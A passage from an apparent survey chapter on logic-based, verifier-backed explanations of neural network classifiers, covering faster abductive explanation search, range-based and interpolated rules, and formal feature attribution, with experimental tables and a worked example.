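- **Narrow counterexample search:** It takes the point that came closest to changing the class in the previous query and moves only the newly freed features. This is a much smaller space to search, and a counterexample there is likely if the previous point was already a near miss.
- **Switching to single checks:** It begins with binary search, but after the first failure on a single feature it checks the rest one by one, since long runs of features that can be free are then unlikely.

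De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with one-by-one deletion and binary search on two small networks. All three methods used the same verifier and the same feature order, so their explanations were the same size and only their running times differed.

| ReLUs | Data and radius | Size in pixels | One by one | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST, 10% | 70.9 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
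| 20 | Traffic signs, 5% | 352.3 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | MNIST, 20% | 82.7 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs, 10% | 287.0 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10, 0.8% | 204.2 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

On a traffic sign network with 100 ReLUs, saved splits cut the time from 477 to 275 seconds. Adding the narrow search helped most, cutting it to 55 seconds, and switching to single checks then cut it to 30. Saved splits didn't help on the larger networks below, where a split that is useful for one query is less likely to be useful for the next.

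FaVeX also has its own traversal order, which ranks features by a lower bound on the gap between the scores of the predicted class and the closest competing class. VeriX+ uses only the predicted class's score. On CIFAR-10 with 100 ReLUs, the FaVeX order reduced explanations from 223 pixels to 204. On MNIST with 100 ReLUs, the VeriX+ order gave shorter explanations, with 77 pixels compared with 83 for the better of the two FaVeX orders.

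### Proved, refuted and undecided features

On large networks, many checks time out, and an ordinary explanation doesn't distinguish features that must be fixed from those the verifier couldn't decide. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort the features into three groups. A feature is proved if the verifier shows that it can be free, refuted if freeing it gives a counterexample, and undecided otherwise. The rule fixes both the refuted and the undecided features, so it is still valid.

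The important change is that undecided features stay free during later checks. We can see the effect on the small network by using interval bounds as the verifier and searching for counterexamples. If we check the features in the order x4, x3, x2, x1, the verifier proves x4 but can't decide x3.

- **If x3 is fixed again**, freeing x2 gives no counterexample, because x3 still supplies the whole contribution. Interval bounds can't prove this, so x2 is undecided too, and only x1 is refuted.
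- **If x3 stays free**, freeing x2 gives the counterexample (1, 0, 0, 1). Now x1 and x2 are both refuted, and only x3 is undecided.

The rule is {x1, x2, x3} either way, but the second run gives more information about it.

The larger tests used two convolutional networks, with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs. The table shows averages for the first ten test images on the smaller network and the first three on the larger one. Each check was limited to 60 seconds.

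| ReLUs | Data and radius | Undecided fixed again | Undecided left free | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | MNIST, 25% | 248 features, 45 min | 255 features, 10 min | 160 | 94 |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10, 3% | 461 features, 150 min | 462 features, 19 min | 210 | 252 |
| 230,000 | MNIST, 25% | 452 features, 239 min | 457 features, 74 min | 207 | 249 |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 6% | 731 features, 425 min | 733 features, 109 min | 467 | 266 |

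When undecided features were fixed again, the verifier found no counterexamples in any of the four tests, even after seven hours on one image. It found hundreds when those features were left free, and the rules were at most 3% longer. Leaving them free was also much faster, because finding a counterexample ends a check that would otherwise run until the time limit.

On an MNIST network with 230,000 ReLUs, binary search was no longer faster than checking pixels one by one. It took 153 minutes, compared with 133, because more than half of the pixels had to stay fixed.

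De Palma and colleagues regard refuted features as more important to the prediction than undecided ones, but the grouping depends on the order in which features are tried. If the run on the small network tries x2 before x3, x2 becomes undecided and x3 refuted, although the two inputs have the same effect. On CIFAR-10 with 25,000 ReLUs, the VeriX+ order gave 262 refuted features instead of 210, in explanations of almost the same size.

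### Networks designed for explanation

The methods so far explain a network without changing it, but training the network differently can also make explanations shorter. Wu and colleagues trained a second copy of their fully connected MNIST network on adversarial examples. Its explanations for correctly classified images averaged 128 pixels, compared with 177 for the original, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower.

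Self-explaining networks output an explanation together with the prediction. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), the source for the earlier description of Σ₂ᵖ, trains networks to output a small sufficient set as the explanation. The trained network can then be used without searching for the set. But the network has only learned to produce such sets, so proving that one is sufficient for a particular instance still takes a query.

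#### Neural additive models

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + … + fₘ(xm)

Each fᵢ can be any curve, but no feature can change the effect of another, which makes even the smallest explanation easy to find. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) rank the features by how far each can lower the score on its own. These losses add up, so freeing the features with the smallest losses first frees as many as possible. Exact losses are hard to compute, so the method uses a verifier to narrow an interval around each loss until no two intervals overlap, which is enough to sort them. A binary search along the sorted list then finds how many features can be free.

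The number of checks on the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The other checks involve one tiny network each and can run in parallel. The table compares this method with deletion, using the better of two traversal orders for size.

| Data | Smallest explanation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
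| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

Deletion was faster on the home-equity data, where sorting the losses took a long time, but its explanations were much longer.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each curve at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues tried this by replacing every check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Sampling took only 5 to 7 seconds and gave shorter explanations. But only 31% of these explanations were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data, because the samples missed dips in the curves.

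#### Adding interactions back

Purely additive models can't represent an interaction like the one between x2 and x3 in the small network, where the effect of one input depends on the other. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that also contain terms for groups of features, such as f₂₃(x2, x3). They prove that finding a smallest explanation for these models is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if the groups have a fixed maximum size, so in the worst case the problem is as hard as it is for an unrestricted network.

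They also find two cases that remain manageable. One is a model whose interactions form small separate clusters. The small network is such a model, because x2 and x3 interact only with each other. For each cluster, the method computes the loss for every choice of free features:

| Cluster | Features freed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | 2 |
| x2 and x3 | either one | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | both | 1 |
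| x4 | x4 | 0.2 |

The instance's score is 0.7, so the total loss has to stay below 0.7. At most, x4 and either x2 or x3 can be free, which gives the two smallest explanations found by hand. For larger models, a MILP solver selects which features to free. Each feature added to a cluster doubles its number of entries, so the clusters have to be small.

The other manageable case uses a stricter condition than sufficiency, in which a feature that occurs in several terms may take a different value in each. The losses of the terms can then be added up even if the clusters are large. Suppose a free feature x2 occurs in two terms. When x2 is 0 the terms are −2 and 3, and when x2 is 1 they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the class cannot change. But if x2 can take a different value in each term, both terms can be −2, and the stricter condition fails. A set that meets the condition is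 always sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular datasets with pairwise interactions and a radius of 0.1. With small clusters, the method gave the shortest explanations on all nine, as the theory guarantees, and was the fastest on seven. On the home-equity data, it kept 21% of the features and took 12 minutes, while deletion kept at least 55% and took about 50 minutes. The stricter condition gave the shortest explanations on only four datasets but was the fastest on eight.

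These models are somewhat less flexible, however. In a test on bike-rental data, accuracy rose from 0.916 to 0.930 when the model allowed interactions among up to four features instead of two. But the clusters also grew, and the method had much more trouble finishing. All of these tests used tabular data. An image classifier usually needs interactions among many pixels, so it is unlikely to break up into small clusters.

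### The largest networks so far

The largest network in these experiments has 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. De Palma and colleagues got valid rules for it in one to two hours per image, but only for three images from each dataset. On MNIST the rules fixed 457 of 784 pixels, and more than half of those pixels were undecided, so the rules could be far from minimal. The network had also been trained to be easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

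Proving that a rule is minimal is possible only for much smaller networks. De Palma and colleagues put the limit in earlier work at 20 to 60 ReLUs. The number of inputs also matters, since Huang and Marques-Silva could explain aircraft networks that had 300 ReLUs but only five inputs.

All of these networks pass their inputs forward through linear layers and ReLUs. A transformer, the design behind large language models, also multiplies computed values together and uses softmax inside its layers. Splitting a ReLU into two linear cases doesn't remove those operations, so a verifier needs separate bounds for them. De Palma and colleagues expect that verifiers will have to improve before other architectures can be explained at scale. They also call their largest networks small compared with those in many real applications.

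## Rules over ranges of values

An abductive explanation fixes its features at the instance's exact values. A loan rule that begins "if income = 41,237" applies to almost no other applicant, even if the network treats incomes of 41,000 and 42,000 the same. A radius doesn't help, because it limits only the free features. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, give the example of a patient's height, where "between 1.75 m and 1.84 m" is more informative than "1.825 m". Their inflated explanations widen each fixed value to a set of values that keeps the guarantee.

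### Widening one feature at a time

An inflated explanation consists of an abductive explanation S and, for each feature i in S, a set Eᵢ that contains the instance's value vi. Together they satisfy

∀x ∈ F: (xi ∈ Eᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

Each Eᵢ must also be maximal, meaning that adding any other value to it, with the other sets unchanged, would break the guarantee. The satisfiability query barely changes. For example, it lets x1 be anything from 0.8 to 1 instead of fixing it at 1. An "unsatisfiable" result still means that the rule holds.

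The procedure is similar to deletion:

1. Find an abductive explanation and put its features in some order.
2. Take the next feature. If it is a category, such as a car's colour, add the other values one at a time and keep each one for which the solver finds no counterexample.
3. If it is a number, check whether its range can extend to the highest possible value. If not, raise the upper limit in steps of size δ until the solver finds a counterexample, then go back one step. Do the same for the lower limit.
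4. Keep the new range and move on to the next feature.

Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that grades students. The final score is the higher of 0.3·quiz + 0.6·exam + 0.1·homework and the mark for an optional project. A score of at least 7 but below 9 is a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, which gives a B. The quiz and project marks are an abductive explanation for this grade.

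With steps of 0.2, the quiz mark can rise to 6.6. Full marks for the exam and homework would then give a score of 8.98, just short of an A. The quiz mark can also fall to 0, because the project alone earns a B. The project mark can range from 7 to 8.8. The rule is now "if the quiz mark is at most 6.6 and the project mark is from 7 to 8.8, then B", which covers many more students. The quiz mark could go up to almost 6.67, but another step of 0.2 would take it past that limit.

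Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests with 100 trees, not on neural networks. Across 38 datasets, it took 7.11 seconds on average and 144 seconds on the slowest. On all but three datasets, it widened the range of every feature in the rules. Trees make this easier because, unlike ReLU networks, they compare each feature with a limited number of thresholds, so the solver only has to try the intervals between them.

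### Why there is no single widest rule

In the small network, we can widen the abductive explanation {x1, x2}, with x3 and x4 free. If x2 stays at 1, the lowest possible score is 2·x1 − 1.5, so x1 can fall to any value above 0.75. We then can't widen x2, because if it were even slightly below 1, an x1 just above 0.75 could give a "no". If we widen x2 first, x2 gets a range and x1 has to stay fixed.

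| What is widened first | Range of x1 | Range of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, as far as possible | above 0.75 | exactly 1 |
| x2, as far as possible | exactly 1 | above 0.5 |
| x2, but only down to 0.75 | above 0.875 | 0.75 to 1 |

All three rules are valid, and none contains another. Combining the first two into "x1 above 0.75 and x2 above 0.5" would give an invalid rule, because the input (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) has a score of −0.3. There are infinitely many other choices, since the bound on x2 could be any value between 0.5 and 1.

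The order of the features therefore matters, as it does in deletion. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues note in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey of logic-based explanations, that features early in the order usually get wider ranges and that the resulting box rarely has the largest possible volume. Finding the box with the largest volume requires a different and harder search.

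Izza and colleagues suggest that the procedure could also start from all the features and drop any whose range grows to cover every possible value. They expect the remaining features to form an abductive explanation, but the small network is an exception. If we start with x1, it can fall to just above 0.65 while the others stay at 1. x2 can then take any value, after which neither x3 nor x4 can move at all. The resulting rule keeps x1, x3 and x4, although x4 is irrelevant, so it is safer to find the minimal set first.

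### Finding each limit by optimisation

Smaller steps find a limit more precisely but take more queries. Lowering x1 from 1 to its limit of 0.75 takes 25 queries in steps of 0.01. Steps of 0.2 take two queries but stop at 0.8, short of the limit. Binary search is a good compromise and needs about seven queries for a precision of 0.01.

The Onestep method in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) finds each limit by solving one optimisation problem instead of moving in steps. In the small network, a MILP solver could find the counterexample with the highest x1 while x2 is 1. Its x1 is 0.75, so every higher value is safe.

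With Onestep, the first features can still widen so much that the others can't. A second method, Twostep, holds back some features at first so that others can widen too, as in the last row of the table above. Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets, using support vector machines and ReLU networks. Twostep's rules covered up to 72.6% more inputs but took about 56% longer to compute. The researchers counted both real and synthetic inputs, because a small dataset may have few rows that match a given rule.

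### Regions that relate several features

An inflated explanation of numeric features is normally a box, where each feature has its own range, independent of the others. The small network's boundary has a different shape. With x3 and x4 free, the output is guaranteed to be "yes" exactly when 2·x1 + x2 > 2.5. This one inequality covers all three boxes in the table, because a high x1 can make up for a low x2.

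Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) allow rules over ranges of values in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. A space explanation is any formula about the inputs that guarantees a class, so boxes and abductive explanations are special cases. They find these formulas using Craig interpolation, a technique from logic and program verification.

Suppose two groups of constraints, A and B, contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula I that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. Here, A fixes every input at its value in the instance. B contains the network, the allowed range of each input, and the requirement that the class differs from the instance's class. I describes a region of inputs. This region includes the instance because I follows from A, and every allowed input in it gets the instance's class because I contradicts B.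 A and B share only the input variables, so I contains no variables for hidden units.

The solver builds I from its proof that A and B contradict each other. For the small network, the proof can have two cases:

- **The second ReLU is off:** This requires x2 + x3 ≤ 1, but in the instance the sum is 2.
- **The second ReLU is on:** The first is then on too, and the score is 2·x1 + 0.2·x4 − 1.5. A "no" requires 2·x1 + 0.2·x4 ≤ 1.5, but in the instance this sum is 2.2.

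The contradiction needs only two facts about the instance, and these form the rule:

x2 + x3 > 1 and 2·x1 + 0.2·x4 > 1.5

No feature has to keep its exact value, and the first inequality shows that x2 and x3 can substitute for each other.

The same proof also gives narrower regions. The inequalities x2 + x3 ≥ 2 and 2·x1 + 0.2·x4 ≥ 2.2 are a valid interpolant, but only the instance satisfies them. Logicians call a formula "weaker" if it covers more inputs. Solvers offer several interpolation algorithms.

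Labbaf and colleagues then shorten the formula with an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of A's constraints that still contradicts B. Removing constraints also makes the rule cover more inputs. In the rule above, neither inequality can be removed.

### How much a rule covers

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of the feature space where a rule applies. We can calculate this share exactly for the small network.

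| Rule | Share of the feature space |
|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 0% |
| x1 > 0.75, x2 = 1 | 0% |
| x1 > 0.875, x2 ≥ 0.75 | 3.1% |
| x1 > 0.75, x2 ≥ 0.5, x3 ≥ 0.5 | 6.25% |
| x2 + x3 > 1, 2·x1 + 0.2·x4 > 1.5 | 15% |
| All inputs with the class "yes" | 22% |

The fourth rule is the largest box of any kind that includes the instance, and the region from the proof is more than twice as large. Any rule that fixes a continuous feature has zero volume. In their survey, Kolárik and colleagues suggest comparing such rules by how many features they fix and by their volume in the remaining features.

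Volume gives every point equal weight, so a large region may contain few realistic inputs. Coverage can instead be defined as the set of rows in a dataset that match the rule. Cooper and Amgoud use this definition for their sample-based explanations, where checking a rule takes time proportional to the number of rows for any classifier. But a rule checked only on those rows may fail on other inputs. A solver can also check whether one rule's region contains another's. This gives a definite answer, but often the regions overlap and neither contains the other.

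### Experiments with interpolation

Labbaf and colleagues tested three datasets. The table shows averages for an algorithm that gives fairly weak formulas, before any shortening.

| Data | Inputs | Neurons in hidden layers | Inequalities in the rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20, 10 | 46 | 0.30 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10.4 s |

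None of these rules fixed a feature at its exact value. The algorithm with the strongest formulas was just as fast, but its rules fixed every feature.

On the heart attack data, abductive explanations left 38% of features free and took 13 solver calls. Boxes freed or widened 79% of features and took about 40 calls and 0.53 seconds. Interpolation needed one call. When Labbaf and colleagues compared the regions, neither the box nor the interpolated region contained the other. Their evidence that interpolation covers more comes mainly from two-dimensional pictures and the count of widened features rather than volumes. Starting interpolation from a finished box did give strictly larger regions.

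Shortening the rules was slow. An ordinary core reduced the heart attack rules from 51 inequalities to 39 in about half a second. Removing every unnecessary inequality left 6.4 on average but took 8 seconds. This full reduction ran out of time on the obesity data. On MNIST, even computing ordinary cores ran out of time for all but the strongest formulas.

Labbaf and colleagues also compared the running time of interpolation with that of VeriX, which uses one query per feature. As they enlarged MNIST images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, VeriX slowed down sharply while interpolation hardly did. When they added hidden layers, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX did.

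### Using which neurons are on

Depth makes the query harder for a general SMT solver, even though it fixes every input and the network's output can be computed in a fraction of a second. The solver has no built-in rule to work through the layers in order. It may try the case where a ReLU is off when the instance turns it on, and then waste time on the consequences.

A method from September 2026 gives the solver this information. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, first run the network on the instance and record which neurons are on. They use the result in two ways:

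- **Guiding:** The solver tries each neuron's recorded state first, layer by layer. It can still try the other state, so the query has the same answer.
- **Fixing:** The encoding keeps only the recorded case of each ReLU. To keep the rule valid, the method adds the condition that the neuron stays in that state.

The rule needs the added conditions because the simplified network is wrong wherever a neuron switches. In the small network, both ReLUs are on at the instance. Fixing them adds x2 + x3 > 1 to the rule, and the class then requires 2·x1 + 0.2·x4 > 1.5. This gives the same region as the proof above, without a case split. The rule leaves out inputs such as (1, 0.9, 0, 1), which the network also classifies as "yes" but with the second ReLU off.

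Fixing every neuron confines the rule to inputs with the same on/off pattern as the instance. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that these inputs form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. If a neuron's sum is close to 0 at the instance, one of those sides is very near the instance, so Kolárik and colleagues suggest leaving such neurons unfixed. They also test a hybrid version that uses gradients to find a nearby input with a different class, leaves the neurons that differ between the two inputs unfixed, and fixes the rest.

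The main experiments used 100 instances per dataset and fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer. The image networks, for traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, had up to 14 layers, and the two medical ones had up to 8. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes.

The original encoding never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing every neuron was fastest on traffic signs and the medical data, but it timed out on deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks because of a weakness in the solver's linear arithmetic. The hybrid avoided this problem and was usually the fastest or second fastest. VeriX was faster than all the new versions only on the heart attack data, and the difference there was slight.

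Fixing neurons widened the rules on heart attack networks with one to four layers, although it might be expected to shrink them. Every region found with guiding alone lay inside the one found by fixing all neurons. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation widens a rule more easily when the constraints are convex. This test used an algorithm that stays fairly close to the instance. With weaker formulas, the regions often overlapped without one containing the other.

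These speeds aren't directly comparable with those of deletion. An abductive explanation has to hold for every value of its free features, while an interpolated region only has to include the values the proof covers. The networks were also small. One with 14 layers of 50 neurons has 700 ReLUs, compared with 230,000 in the largest FaVeX test. Kolárik and colleagues couldn't get VeriX+ to run on their networks and didn't test the other recent methods.

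### Reading a wide rule

A box is easy to read, even if it covers less than it could. VeriX's explanations take up a few kilobytes. The activation-based explanations can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes each, so nobody can read them as rules.

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) recommends reporting only the lowest and highest value of each feature in the region, because these ranges are much shorter than the full list of inequalities. But the guarantee no longer holds if the region isn't a box. For 2·x1 + x2 > 2.5, the ranges are x1 above 0.75 and x2 above 0.5, which is the invalid combination from earlier.

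For images, Kolárik and colleagues compute the darkest image in the region, meaning the one closest to all black in Euclidean distance. The computation takes a few seconds, and the result shows how far the pixels can darken together without changing the class. But this image is only one valid example, so it doesn't show where the region ends.

For tabular data, one can plot the region two features at a time. A projection shows every pair of values that occurs somewhere in the region, so it can make the region look much larger than it is. In the heart attack tests, some projections filled the whole plot although the rule didn't cover the whole feature space. A slice fixes the other features at the instance's values, so the guarantee holds at every point in the slice, but only while the other features keep those values.

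Labbaf and colleagues can also compute a slice directly by widening only the chosen features. In one slice, the network predicts a high risk of heart attack as age rises and blood pressure falls. They present this as a realistic relation, but doctors usually associate heart attacks with high blood pressure. The slice may accurately show a relation that the network has learned wrongly.

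## Computing feature importance from many rules

A single abductive explanation doesn't rank the features. In the small network, the rule for {x1, x2} doesn't show that x3 could take the place of x2, that nothing could take the place of x1, or that x4 is never needed. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, give the example of a loan model that approves an application if at least one of these conditions holds:

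- The applicant is over 20 and wants the loan for education.
- The applicant's credit score is above 700.
- The applicant's bank balance is above 50,000.

An applicant who meets all three conditions has three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {balance}. The credit score guarantees approval by itself, while age does so only together with the purpose. Someone who sees only the first explanation might still think that age mattered more than the credit score.

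The full list of abductive explanations doesn't have this gap. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it contains one of these explanations, so the list determines which combinations of features guarantee the prediction. But the list may contain thousands of rules, so researchers condense it into one number per feature.

### Relevant and necessary features

In the simplest summary, a feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, necessary if it occurs in all of them, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. In the small network, only x1 is necessary. In the loan example, all four features are relevant and none is necessary.

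Contrastive explanations also determine which features are relevant or necessary. By the hitting-set theorem from the first section, every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A feature is therefore relevant exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation, and necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation by itself. The loan applicant loses approval only if all three conditions fail, so the contrastive explanations are {age, credit score, balance} and {purpose, credit score, balance}. All four features are relevant because each occurs in at least one of these sets, and none is necessary because neither set contains only one feature.

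Necessity therefore takes only one query. Relevance is harder to decide. A feature i is relevant exactly when

∃S: S is sufficient ∧ S without i is not sufficient

Any abductive explanation inside such a set S must contain i, because otherwise S without i would still be sufficient. Deciding relevance therefore has the same two layers as searching for a smallest explanation, so it is in the class Σ₂ᵖ.

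*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) draws on *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) to show that deciding whether a feature is relevant can be as hard as any problem in that class. This is true of classifiers that, like the loan model, answer "yes" when all the conditions in at least one group hold. ReLU networks can compute any such classifier, so the result also applies to them.

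One way to decide relevance is to give a solver the whole formula, with both layers. Another is abstraction refinement, in which one solver generates a candidate set, a second tests it, and each failure rules out further candidates. Marques-Silva reports that abstraction refinement was orders of magnitude faster for random forests.

### Formal feature attribution

Relevance doesn't distinguish a feature that occurs in one rule from a feature that occurs in a thousand. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey therefore define the formal feature attribution (FFA) of a feature i as the share of abductive explanations that contain it:

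FFA(i) = |{X ∈ A : i ∈ X}| / |A|

Here A is the set of all abductive explanations of the instance. The small network has two, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, so the FFA values of its four inputs are (1, ½, ½, 0). A feature with value 0 is irrelevant, and a feature with value 1 is necessary.

A feature in a two-feature rule arguably contributes more to the guarantee than a feature in a ten-feature rule. Weighted FFA takes this into account by dividing each rule's weight equally among its features:

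weighted FFA(i) = (Σ 1/|X| for every X in A that contains i) / |A|

For the small network, this gives (½, ¼, ¼, 0). Weighted values add up to 1 unless the empty set is the explanation, while FFA values add up to the average number of features in a rule, which is 2 for this network. In the loan example, every feature has an FFA of ⅓, but the weighted version gives ⅓ each to credit score and balance and ⅙ each to age and purpose.

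Both measures depend on the allowed inputs because the rules do. The table uses the explanations found earlier for the small network at different radii.

| Radius ε | Abductive explanations | FFA of x1, x2, x3, x4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | the empty set | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.34 | {x1}, {x4} | ½, 0, 0, ½ |
| 0.4 | {x1} | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.8 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x1, x4} | 1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 1 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} | 1, ½, ½, 0 |

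At a radius of 0.34, x4 has the same FFA as x1, although x1's weight in the score is ten times as large. FFA measures how often a feature helps guarantee the class, which can be very different from how strongly it changes the score.

### Listing all the rules

Exact FFA requires every abductive explanation. The usual way to list them is MARCO, an algorithm from research on contradictory constraints, which finds the abductive and contrastive explanations together. It can aim at either kind. When it aims at contrastive explanations, it works as follows:

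1. Compute a minimal hitting set Y of the abductive explanations found so far, skipping any set already recorded. If there is none left, stop.
2. Free the features in Y, fix all the others, and ask the solver for a counterexample.
3. If there is one, record Y as a contrastive explanation.
4. If there is none, the features outside Y are sufficient. Reduce them to an abductive explanation by deletion and record it.
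5. Return to step 1.

In step 3, Y is already minimal. Any smaller subset of Y would contain no feature from at least one known abductive explanation, so that explanation's features would all stay fixed and guarantee the class. In step 4, the explanation is always new because it shares no feature with Y, while every known one shares at least one.

On the small network, with deletion in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, the run takes four rounds.

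| Round | Features freed | Counterexample | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | abductive: {x1, x3} |
| 2 | x1 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | contrastive: {x1} |
| 3 | x3 | none | abductive: {x1, x2} |
| 4 | x2, x3 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | contrastive: {x2, x3} |

The only minimal hitting sets of {x1, x3} and {x1, x2} are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Both are already recorded, so the lists are complete.

When MARCO targets abductive explanations instead, it proposes sets of features to fix. If a set is insufficient, it extracts a contrastive explanation from the remaining features. On the small network, the first two rounds produce the contrastive explanations {x2, x3} and {x1}, and the first abductive explanation appears only in round 3.

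When MARCO searches for contrastive explanations, it finds abductive ones sooner. Its early candidates are small because there are few known sets to hit. Freeing a few features rarely changes the class, so most early candidates fail, and each failure yields an abductive explanation. When MARCO searches for abductive explanations instead, its early failures yield contrastive ones, because fixing a few features is rarely enough to guarantee the class.

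#### Why there is no shortcut through contrastive explanations

The number of rules can be very large. Suppose an instance has 20 contrastive explanations, each a separate pair of features. An abductive explanation must then contain one feature from each pair, and there are more than a million ways to choose them. In this example, we can calculate FFA without listing the rules, because by symmetry every feature has a value of ½. In general, however, FFA isn't easy to compute even from a complete list of contrastive explanations.

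*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2024) states that computing FFA from such a list is #P-hard, even if every contrastive explanation has only two features. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, and researchers consider its hardest problems even harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ. The count in the published proof is wrong in some cases, such as a chain of five features in which each neighbouring pair is a contrastive explanation, but a simpler argument gives the same result.

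Suppose that all the contrastive explanations are pairs and that there are N abductive explanations. Add a feature f that forms a contrastive pair with each of the others. An abductive explanation must now contain either f or every other feature. The first option gives the N old explanations with f added, and the second gives one more. The FFA of f is therefore N/(N + 1), so computing it also gives N. Finding N is the same as counting the minimal vertex covers of a graph, which is #P-complete.

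### Stopping early

MARCO can stop at any time and estimate FFA from the rules it has found. After round 1 on the small network, the estimate is (1, 0, 1, 0). After round 3 it is exact, although MARCO has to rule out further candidates to confirm this.

Every recorded rule is a proved abductive explanation, so any feature with an estimate above 0 is relevant, even if the run is unfinished. An estimate of 0 doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. For example, x2 is relevant but has an estimate of 0 after round 1. An estimate of 1 doesn't prove that a feature is necessary either, but one query can determine whether it is.

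Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey measured how quickly the estimates improve, using boosted trees rather than neural networks. They shrank images to 10 by 10 pixels so that they could list every abductive explanation and compute exact FFA for comparison. Two tasks used handwritten digits and the third used chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. The table gives averages over 15 test images per task. The first number in each cell is the error, the sum of the differences from exact FFA over all 100 pixels. The second is Kendall's tau, which compares the two pixel rankings and ranges from 1 if they are identical to −1 if they are reversed.

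| Task | 10 s | 60 s | 120 s | 600 s | 1,200 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 5.74; 0.49 | 4.97; 0.62 | 4.62; 0.65 | 3.37; 0.74 | 2.67; 0.80 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 4.16; 0.52 | 2.94; 0.70 | 2.50; 0.77 | 1.42; 0.85 | 1.01; 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.37; 0.58 | 3.78; 0.79 | 3.39; 0.80 | 2.22; 0.89 | 1.64; 0.92 |

With 120 times as much computation, the error fell by 53% to 76%. An error of 5.74 averages less than 0.06 per pixel, but this average may make the estimate look better than it is, because it includes irrelevant pixels, which have no error. It is fairer to compare the error with the sum of the exact FFA values, which equals the average length of a rule. An error of 5.74 is small if rules average 60 pixels and large if they average 15.

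The estimated pixel rankings agreed only moderately with the exact ones after ten seconds, but closely after 20 minutes. The early estimates are therefore good enough to find some of the important pixels, but not to decide which of two pixels of similar importance matters more.

For full-size images of 28 by 28 pixels, Yu and colleagues couldn't compute exact FFA, so they used the estimate after two hours as the reference. The error on the digits 1 and 3 fell from 9.44 after ten seconds to 2.69 after an hour, so the estimates were stabilizing, but the two-hour estimate could itself be far from exact. The paper acknowledges that whether estimates converge quickly in general is an open question.

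### Switching targets during the run

Targeting contrastive explanations gives good early estimates but takes much longer to finish. Most contrastive explanations are shorter than abductive ones, so the algorithm frees only a few features and then must run deletion over nearly all the others to extract one abductive explanation. When targeting abductive explanations, the algorithm confirms each one with a single query.

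Yu, Farr and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method first targets contrastive explanations and compares the sizes of the last 50 explanations of each kind. It switches to targeting abductive explanations when the abductive ones are on average at least twice as long as the contrastive ones, or when a new contrastive explanation is within one feature of the recent average. The second condition is meant to detect when the abductive explanations found so far are varied enough. The method keeps everything it found before the switch.

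They tested it on 75 instances, again with boosted trees. The table gives the average time to reach exact FFA.

| Data | Abductive explanations | Aiming at abductive | Aiming at contrastive | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | 15,781 | 9,351 s | 14,787 s | 9,971 s |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 4,028 | 2,844 s | 7,412 s | 2,959 s |
| Chest X-rays | 8,803 | 1,972 s | 8,344 s | 2,016 s |
| Sarcastic headlines | 12,542 | 670 s | 33,391 s | 975 s |
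| Disaster tweets | 22,853 | 1,439 s | 32,625 s | 1,626 s |

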